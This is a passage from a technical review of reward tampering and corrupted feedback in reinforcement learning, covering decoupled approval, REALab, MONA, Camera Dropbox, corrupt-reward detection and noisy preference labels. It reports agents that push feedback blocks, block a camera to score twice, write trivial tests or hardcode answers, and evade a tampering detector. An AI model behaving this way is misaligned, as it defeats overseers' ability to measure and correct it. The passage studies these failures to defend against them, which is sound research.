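In another approach, current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now, even if it expects a different one later. It doesn't need to infer a hidden goal. In an example from the same paper, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses the tiles to make both rocks and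 diamonds valuable, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current function gains nothing from using the tiles this way.

Such an agent may still have a reason to avoid the user. If it foresees that a correction will make it stop collecting rocks, the correction is a loss under its current reward function. If the agent instead plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to use the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

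This method doesn't protect the inputs to the reward function. An unaltered function may still give full reward for a picture of a diamond taped over the camera, and the 2021 paper treats that as a separate problem with separate remedies. The method also needs a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. A personal assistant can't ask its user to rate thousands of them before every action. It gets a rating after it has acted, when the action may already have changed how the user rates.

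### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. Its agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating that accounts for an action's expected long-term consequences. The agent can therefore choose whatever earns the most approval now and ignore later ratings.

Even so, an action can corrupt its own rating. In the corrupt-feedback MDP from the first section, the supervisor's true reply to a query k in state s is δ(s, k), but the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function and s′ is the state after the agent has acted. If the query is about the action the agent has just taken, an action that leads to a corrupt state s′ can cause its own high rating.

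Decoupled approval breaks this link by using a separate query action, which is the action the supervisor rates. (Asking about room 2 from room 1, the remedy for the faulty camera, is also decoupled feedback, but about another state.) At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π and, independently, a query action k from the same policy.
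3. It takes action a, which leads to state s′.
4. It receives the supervisor's rating of k, possibly corrupted. Call this observed rating d̃.
5. It changes the policy's parameters by α · d̃ · ∇log π(k | s), where α is a small step size.

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇log π(k | s) makes the query action k more probable. A high rating therefore makes k more likely in future, whatever action the agent took. Ordinary approval learning is the same algorithm with k = a, where a is the action taken.

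The agent could get a similar effect more simply by proposing each action and waiting for a rating before acting. Even a tampering action would get an honest rating, because the supervisor would rate it before any tampering took place. With decoupling, the agent doesn't have to wait.

### Why the corruption cancels

Suppose that corruption adds an amount c(s′) to the rating, and that this amount depends on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. The observed rating is then δ(s, k) + c(s′). Leaving out the step size, the average update is

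E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)]

The first term is the update that the agent would get from honest ratings. In the second term, c(s′) depends on the action a, while the gradient depends on the query k. The agent draws a and k independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The second factor is always zero. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, we can write it as a sum over the possible queries:

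Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. A bonus added equally to every query therefore has no effect on average. If k = a, the corruption and the gradient both depend on the same action, so the average no longer splits into two factors.

Consider an agent with two actions, "help", with a true approval of 1, and "press", with a true approval of 0. Pressing adds 5 to the next score, which is the rating for that step. Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time, and its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of pressing. The gradient is then +0.5 for a query about "press" and −0.5 for a query about "help".

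| Action taken | Query action | Observed score | Change in log-odds of "press" (step size 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 | −0.5 |
| Help | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Help | 6 | −3 |
| Press | Press | 5 | +2.5 |

In ordinary approval learning, the agent gets ratings only for the action it takes, so only the first and last rows occur. The average change is +1, and the agent learns to press the button. In decoupled learning, all four rows are equally likely and the average change is −0.25, the same as if the button did nothing.

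The result doesn't depend on how often the agent presses. If it presses with probability p, the button adds 5p to the average score of each query, giving 1 + 5p for "help" and 5p for "press", so the gap is still 1. But corruption makes learning noisier. Single updates in the table range from −3 to +2.5, compared with −0.5 to 0 without the button, so the agent needs more ratings to find the right direction.

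### When it doesn't cancel

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption that every query gets the same bonus is too strong for many real settings. Some violations are mild. If pressing replaces every score with 5, the agent learns nothing on the steps when it presses, but the other steps still favour "help". The gap in average scores is 1 − p, which is positive unless the agent always presses.

Decoupling does much worse if pressing inflates only the ratings of "press". The average score for "press" is then 5p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent presses, while "help" still scores 1. Decoupling therefore works only while the agent presses less than 20% of the time. An agent that starts at 10% sees an average of 0.5 for "press" and learns to press less, while one that starts at 30% sees an average of 1.5 and learns to press more. If the bonus were 50, the threshold would be 2%.

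Uesato and colleagues call these "self-aggrandizing actions" and suggest that guarantees might still hold if the agent rarely chooses them. The assistant's addictive game may well be such a case, since a user hooked on games will probably give higher ratings to games in particular. Decoupling would then help only if the assistant already seldom recommended such games.

Decoupling doesn't protect against an outsider who adds 5 to every rating of "press". "Press" then scores 5 and the alternative scores 1 even if the agent never presses, so the agent learns to press. Decoupling also doesn't correct for raters who prefer longer answers, because their bias depends on the query, not on what the agent did. Random rating errors average out, as they do in ordinary learning. Adding the same amount to every rating would only add noise, so an attacker who can choose which ratings to change has no reason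 to do it.

Even with an equal bonus for every query, independent sampling isn't enough for some algorithms, such as a version of Q-learning that Uesato and colleagues built to estimate the approval for each action. While its policy favours pressing, the agent presses often and also asks often about pressing, so many inflated scores go into the estimate for "press". While its policy favours helping, the agent asks often about helping and gets uninflated scores, which bring the inflated estimate for "help" back down. Because the policy changes during training, queries about pressing tend to coincide with pressing over the whole run, even though the action and the query are drawn independently at each step.

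The remedy is to divide the size of each update by the probability of the query, so that rare queries count for more. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a two-action problem like the button example, with a corruption of 10. The learner favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 runs without it. Ordinary approval learning did so in none.

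### The REALab experiment

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper when they can. It stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw, so rewards have no protected channel. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues used a simulated approver instead of human raters. They first trained an agent with direct access to the true rewards, then used its estimates of each action's long-term value as the approval signal. They did not design the approver to penalise tampering.

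An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results come from two training runs per method, except for standard reinforcement learning, which had three.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
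| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline for accidental tampering. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but 6% of its episodes counted as tampering. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval (the algorithm described above) had the same rate.

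Approval and short-sightedness accounted for most of the fall from 78%, before any decoupling. Standard agents went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents with ordinary approval collected apples and tampered only when their route took them past a block. Decoupling then reduced the tampering rate from 18% to 6% for policy gradients and from 26% to 12% for Q-learning. The policy-gradient return also rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but returns could differ by nearly 1 between runs, so the increase is too small to be meaningful. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning also favors the approval methods, because their approver already knew how to do the task.

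In a second task, where the approver did penalise tampering, the policy-gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes both with and without decoupling. So decoupling may matter mainly when the supervisor can't recognise tampering and a chance to tamper is close to the agent's ordinary route.

A separate test used 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds in which corruption added the same amount to every query. Decoupled policy gradients earned at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%. REALab doesn't satisfy that condition, so the proof can't fully explain the good result there. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method tolerates some violations of the condition as long as tampering stays rare.

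They also tried penalising standard agents with a learned tampering detector, but the agents eventually found ways to tamper without setting it off.

It isn't clear how well decoupled approval would work with people. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than human supervisors could rate. Decoupled ratings are also harder to give, because the supervisor has to judge an action without seeing its result. The assistant's user, for example, would have to say how good a different reply would have been. Decoupling also doesn't correct approval that was wrong to begin with.

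### Removing incentives across steps

An action can also corrupt the ratings of later actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem, called multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps that work together, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the lack of monitoring.

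MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward enters the sum. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

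A change to the button example shows how MONA differs from decoupling. Suppose pressing adds 5 to the score of the next action instead of its own. Over two steps, an ordinary reinforcement learner gets 0 + 6 = 6 for pressing and then helping, and 2 for helping twice, so it learns to press first. A MONA agent compares only the first step's scores, 0 for pressing and 1 for helping, so it helps. But if pressing adds 5 to its own score, the MONA agent compares 5 with 1 and presses. Decoupled approval is designed for that case. The REALab agents with ordinary approval behaved much as this comparison predicts. They used the blocks within reach but didn't seek out others.

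Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path leads from its action through that thing to what it is maximising. For a MONA agent, such paths run through the present reward and approval but not through later states or rewards. The agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

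In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned a reward for correct tests and the second for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the second one influence the first step. This produced better code, despite a lower measured reward. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers left room for improvement by telling the model that it was a bad programmer.

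Removing the incentive to write trivial tests doesn't create an incentive to write thorough ones. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, one of MONA's designers, in a 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, since a trivial test would score as well as a thorough one if only correctness counted. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably also rated thorough ones slightly higher, as a human would. MONA therefore depends on the overseer rating the first step of a hack at least slightly lower than honest work, even without seeing where it leads.

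The second step also had a loophole, because the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't protect against this, so the researchers relied on a penalty for long code. They argue that hacks within one step are easier to detect, so a designer should make each step short enough for the overseer to judge. The right length depends on the agent, because a very capable one could do a lot of damage in a single step.

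### Where the approval comes from

The guarantee depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If the overseer waits for the episode to end and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues tried a less extreme version, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result determined the approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to set up a hack for the frozen model to complete.

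Predictions can cause the same trouble. A prediction market might correctly forecast that an action will lead to a high score without anyone caring how the score is achieved. Filan raises a related objection, from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, that an overseer who misjudges the future can reward a bad long-term plan at its first step. Suppose a business agent proposes a corporate structure that will make money through fraud. An overseer who foresees the profit but not the fraud may approve it. One who foresees both will object, and one who foresees neither has no special reason to approve. Lindner accepts that a harmful policy could score best under MONA in such cases, but thinks training is unlikely to find it.

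The safest overseers approve only of steps whose value they can see, which lowers performance when the agent knows better. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned move 37 from the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan disagrees about the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had, so a MONA agent could still surpass its overseer. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

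A small gridworld called Camera Dropbox illustrates the dependence on approval. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms the original contrast between the two methods using data released by the MONA researchers, not new training runs. The first two rows of the table come from those data, and the third comes from Heath's own experiment with an approver that had to learn what to approve.

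| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approver was two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack, and the approval was the difference between them. The agent didn't hack, but it seldom completed the task either. This was the best of several configurations, most of which Heath ran only once. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first, so the 0% hack rate is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

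Both kinds of approval also relied on knowledge that a designer may not have. The exact approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended. The learned version needed labelled examples of hacking to train its second classifier, and a designer can't label them without being able to recognise a hack.

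## Can an agent tell which observations are corrupt?

An agent that receives nothing but ratings has no labelled examples of corruption to learn from, and the ratings alone may not tell it which of them are wrong. In the first section, seven reports for A and three for B left an agent at even odds because it thought the flip rate ε was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Its beliefs after the ten reports show why:

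| What the person wants | Flip rate ε | Chance that a report names A | Probability after the ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 48.4% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 48.4% |
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6% |

The agent is now 97% sure that either the person wants A and the source is usually right, or the person wants B and the source is usually wrong. A prior opinion about the source would favour one of these cases. If the agent starts out thinking that an error rate of 0.3 is nine times as likely as 0.7, the ten reports give odds of about 7 to 1 on A. More reports can't raise the odds above 9 to 1, because the agent can't be surer that the person wants A than it was at the start that the source is usually right.

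The same symmetry appears in language-model training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each preference label a weight w between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted). Reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the training objective unchanged. The method chooses between the two solutions by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which trusts the labels. It therefore relies on the labels being broadly right and cannot test whether they are.

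### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for corrupt-reward MDPs. Suppose that the true reward function and the corruption function could be anything at all. Then every world with true reward R and corruption function C has a mirror world, in which

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world turns good states into bad ones, and its corruption function undoes the change before the agent sees it. The observed reward is still C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)). For the robot in the first section, the true rewards were 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, and in the mirror world they would be 0.2 and 1. The robot observes 0.8 and 1 in both worlds, but in the mirror world the shower reading is correct and the kitchen reading is false.

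Since the observations match, the agent behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns G per step in the first world, it earns 1 − G in the second. Let M and m be the most and the least any agent could earn per step in the first world. The agent's regret there is M − G. The most any agent could earn in the second world is 1 − m, so the agent's regret there is (1 − m) − (1 − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

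M − m is also the regret of the worst possible agent in the first world, so in this sense no agent can be more than a factor of 2 better than the worst one. In the example, M − m is 0.8. A robot that stays in the kitchen loses nothing in one world and 0.8 per step in the other. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.4 per step in both, and no robot can guarantee a smaller loss. The factor of 2 comes from hedging, since the agent has learned nothing about which world it is in.

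The premise is extreme, because few designers would take a sensor that inverts every reading as seriously as one that works. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising. It is useful in practice for testing methods of finding corrupt observations, because any such method must rest on an assumption that rules out a world where every reading is inverted.

### Safe states and majority votes

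Everitt and colleagues exclude it by limiting where corruption can occur. Some states are safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and whatever the agent observes there is true. At most q of the other states are corrupt. These limits don't help an agent that can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state, which is why the CR agent could do so badly with just two corrupt states.

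The agent also needs decoupled feedback. In state s, it observes a reward for a randomly chosen state s′, which may be somewhere else. A corrupt state can falsify anything the agent observes from it, but nothing the agent observes from other states. The agent can then learn the true reward of s′ if it can observe s′ either

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

The second condition lets the agent take a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent can observe s′ from five states, at most two observations are false, so at least three give the true value. With four states, the vote could split two against two.

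Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose rewards are either 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt.

| Agent | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decoupled feedback | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | (0, 1) |
| Plain reinforcement learner | State 1 is 0 | State 2 is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

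For the agent with decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt. The plain learner can rule out only (1, 0). The theorem requires three viewpoints when q is 1, but two are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which one.

Plain reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, since each state is observed only from itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does somewhat better because a person's action gives information about the states within a few steps, but that may still give fewer than 2q viewpoints. Stories do better still, because a novel or a news report can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. Occasional careful human evaluation can meet the first condition if a supervisor rates situations from outside while the agent is back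 in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and careful evaluation the safest of the four.

The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but that time could be very long. For a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, the proof's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and one that explored sensibly would be much faster.

A bigger concern is that corruption may depend on what the supervisor is asked about rather than where the agent is. A supervisor who is wrong about showers will be wrong about them in the laboratory too. Everitt and colleagues intend their assumption for faulty sensors, and say that irrational demonstrators and mistaken evaluators probably call for a different one.

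### When the sources share an error

Suppose the robot asks about the shower from five rooms, expecting at most two false answers. If all five answers pass through the same faulty microphone, all five can be false and still agree. The robot can't distinguish this from five uncorrupted answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the effective number of independent votes

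9 / (1 + 8φ) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Standard ways of giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about one time in ten thousand if their errors were independent.

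Unexpected agreement can also have a more favourable explanation. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to compare the electronic structures of the same 200 pairs of crystals. The researchers also had a numerical score for the property being studied. If two experts each departed from the score at random on 20% of the crystal pairs, they would disagree with each other on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out.

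Kohli treats similar agreement as shared error because the models disagree with a human majority that Kohli takes to be correct. If Okabe and colleagues had taken the score to be correct, their experts would have looked like a panel with correlated errors. The pattern of agreement can't show which standard is right.

### Sudden jumps in reward

An agent with only one viewpoint per state can still compare neighbouring states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward changes gradually. The designer supplies a distance d between states such that

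|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y. Corrupt states have to stand out by breaking this rule more than any uncorrupted state does. The algorithm counts how often each state's observed reward breaks the rule and starts with the worst offender. It marks a state as corrupt if the state still conflicts with any unmarked one, and stops at the first state that doesn't. Under the assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states.

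In one of their gridworlds, a corner tile shows a reward of 11, while the tiles beside it show 7 and 6. Neighbouring tiles are at distance 1, so their rewards should differ by at most 1. The algorithm therefore marks the corner as corrupt and replaces its reward with the lowest value that the surrounding rewards allow. The neighbour with 7 implies a reward of at least 6, which is the corner's true value.

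An agent that trusted the observed rewards earned a true return of 48 in this world. With the detection algorithm, it earned 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, though it needed nearly twice as many episodes. Mancuso and colleagues guarantee this result only when at least one best route avoids every corrupt tile. The agent also earned 64 in a second world where the best route crossed corrupt tiles, because the replacement rewards didn't change which route was best.

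The main objection is that someone has to supply the distance, which requires knowing roughly how the true reward behaves. Real rewards can also jump. A robot that stops just before the edge of a staircase should get a very different reward from one that stops just after it, and a distance that ignored the edge could make a correct reading look corrupt. Conversely, an attacker could raise rewards gradually across a whole region without creating a jump. Inverting every reward leaves the differences between neighbours the same size, so the mirror world is as smooth as the true one, and only the assumption that corruption is spiky excludes it.

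### Asking an adviser

An agent could also avoid corrupt states without observing them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can hand over individual actions to an adviser, such as a person who can steer a robot by remote control, to avoid traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward it can get. The adviser must be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and always has at least a small, fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. A sane adviser can still be a poor guide that chooses at random among safe actions.

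The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser and learns from what the adviser does.

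*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* applies the idea to corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the adviser is reliable. The agent treats such a state as a trap with no reward, so it doesn't need to recognise false rewards. Suppose the house robot thinks the shower is equally likely to be the best place to be or to be corrupt. The adviser steers into the shower at least 10% of the time if it is the best place, and never if it is corrupt. After the adviser has passed the shower 44 times without steering into it, the probability that it is the best place is below 1%, and the robot has never entered it.

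For the version without corrupt states, Kosoy proves that regret per step falls at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead would have about a tenth of the regret per step and make about ten times as many requests for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* shows that an agent can also learn to act well with corrupt states, as long as the adviser never enters one from an uncorrupted state.

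The essay concedes that this requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the adviser must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. For example, an owner who doesn't know that water shorts out the sensor might well steer the robot into the shower. The agent must also start with the right hypothesis among those it considers, and it won't independently take any action that the adviser might never have chosen, even a good one.

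### What a small trusted set buys

A few questions with known answers can break the tie between the two flip rates. Suppose the source of the ten reports also answers ten such questions and gets seven right. The odds that ε is 0.3 rather than 0.7 become about 30 to 1, and the odds on A rise from even to about 15 to 1.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what trusted data can establish when errors may be correlated in any way. They consider language models that label text, for example as toxic or harmless. If a panel calls 70% of replies toxic and nothing limits its errors, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Now suppose that tests against trusted labels show that the panel catches at least a share a of toxic replies and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. If it calls a share w toxic, the true share θ satisfies

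(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

With w = 0.7 and a = b = 0.9, the true share is between 67% and 78%. The calculation doesn't assume that the models err independently. Collecting more votes without further testing wouldn't narrow the range.

A small set of known questions gives only a rough error rate. If a rater gets 20 of 100 wrong, the estimated flip rate is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04. For a pair with a recorded share of 74%, robust DPO's estimate of the true share ranges from 85% to 96% when the flip rate varies by one standard error either way. Halving the standard error takes 400 questions. The questions also have to resemble ordinary ones, or raters may take special care over them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data usually lack a correct answer to check against. Obvious comparisons come closest to having a correct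 answer, but a rater's error rate may be much lower on those than on close calls.

A learner can also use trusted labels to learn how much weight to give each noisy one. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) prove in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that, under ideal conditions, DPO with these weights learns what it would have learned from clean data. For example, if 90% of true labels favor A over B but only 74% of recorded labels do, each label for A needs about 3.2 times the weight of each label for B. One condition is that, for any given pair, the true label doesn't affect the pair's chance of entering the trusted set. Keeping only the pairs on which checkers felt confident could violate this condition.

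Clean labels are expensive, so Qu and colleagues use a consistency test instead. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the weights so that the model's preference stays the same. This can expose preferences that depend on incidental wording, but it misses stable biases, such as always favouring the longer answer.

Other methods estimate reliability from how much annotators agree with each other. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between estimating the true preferences and estimating how often each annotator reports them correctly. Their model assumes that annotators err independently given the true preference, so annotators who share a mistake can look reliable.

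*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that agreement alone can reveal each source's reliability when there are at least three possible answers and wrong reports are spread evenly over the wrong ones. This works even for sources that do worse than chance. With three answers, a source that is right 20% of the time names each wrong answer 40% of the time, so the correct answer is the one it names least. With two answers, a source that is right 30% of the time gives the same reports as one that would be right 70% of the time if the correct answers were reversed. An ordinary preference label has only two possible answers, and even with more, a bias towards length would make the wrong reports uneven.

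Knowing how many labels are wrong still doesn't show which ones are. Luo and colleagues consider a learner that is given the true reward difference m between two answers and a 50% prior that the label is reversed. After seeing that one label, the learner's best guess about whether it is reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 12% for a difference of 2 and 50% for a tie. When they trained a small language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, their method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. The model still won 53% to 55% of comparisons with one trained by plain DPO on clean labels. It also won 53% with no added flips, so most of the advantage probably came from something other than finding the errors.

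To use trusted labels, the designer must also choose whom to trust. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers on 2,885 pairs of answers for which each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs. On those pairs, a designer who trusts one group would count the other group's labels as flipped.

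## Accidental, hostile and self-caused corruption: what occurs and how each method copes

Researchers have measured accidental errors in preference data more often than any other kind of corruption, but their estimates vary widely because they count different things as errors.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people agree with themselves by comparing ratings that the same person had given to closely similar material within two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. Slight differences in meaning may explain some of this, but one person rated an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

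Another test is whether people agree with each other. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, the comparisons of chatbot replies that Anthropic published. Their choices matched the recorded labels 56% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and everyone erred independently at the same rate ε, two people would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 63% would then imply that ε is about 25%, and 56% would imply about 33%.

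Those rates are probably too high, because many pairs have no right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined samples of these disagreements by hand and found that faults such as false statements or garbled text contributed to 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Most of the rest came from differences in taste or unclear requests.

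Some alarming figures measure how often the preferred answer is bad, not how often the label is wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that more than 40% of the preferred answers were inaccurate in a check of 50 HH-RLHF examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to screen 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and classed the preferred answer as unsafe in 82% of them. But an inaccurate answer can still be the better of two, and the PKU-SafeRLHF label marks the safer answer, which needn't be safe. The label misleads only if a developer takes "safer" to mean "safe". That mistake would matter a great deal, because only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

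Software can also corrupt labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that was found only by manual inspection, months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Accidental corruption in real data can thus be very different from a 5% random flip rate.

### Removing or reversing suspect labels

A developer who suspects a label is wrong can remove it or reverse it. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. A model trained with DPO on the altered labels beat the starting model more often than one trained with DPO on the original labels.

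*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) reports a less favourable result for a similar method on HH-RLHF, which scored labels using reward models trained on the same data. Reversing the worst-scoring labels lowered the final model's average reward from 6.00 to 5.25, whereas removing them raised it from 6.00 to 6.33.

One study compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best method removed a label if most of a committee of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The table gives the average reward after training Llama-3-8B, a language model, on each version of the data.

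| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal is safer when the developer is unsure. If half of the suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all corrects one half and corrupts the other, so the data are as noisy as before. Removing them at least eliminates that noise. However, the scores in the table also came from a reward model, which may share some biases with the committee that cleaned the data.

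### Where the errors fall

Purely random errors often do little harm. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend found with clean labels still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, randomizing half the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy from 84% to 76%.

Accuracy can barely fall, though, even when wrong labels have damaged a reward model. When Wu flipped 10% of the HH-RLHF labels at random, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving in a small reward model when 16% of the labels were wrong and in a larger one when 33% were.

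Wu then used these reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random. Yet the corrupted reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which would have looked like steady improvement to a developer watching them.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest ones left it largely intact. In the R3M experiments, however, simulated robots learned very little when the rater reversed the most obvious quarter of the comparisons.

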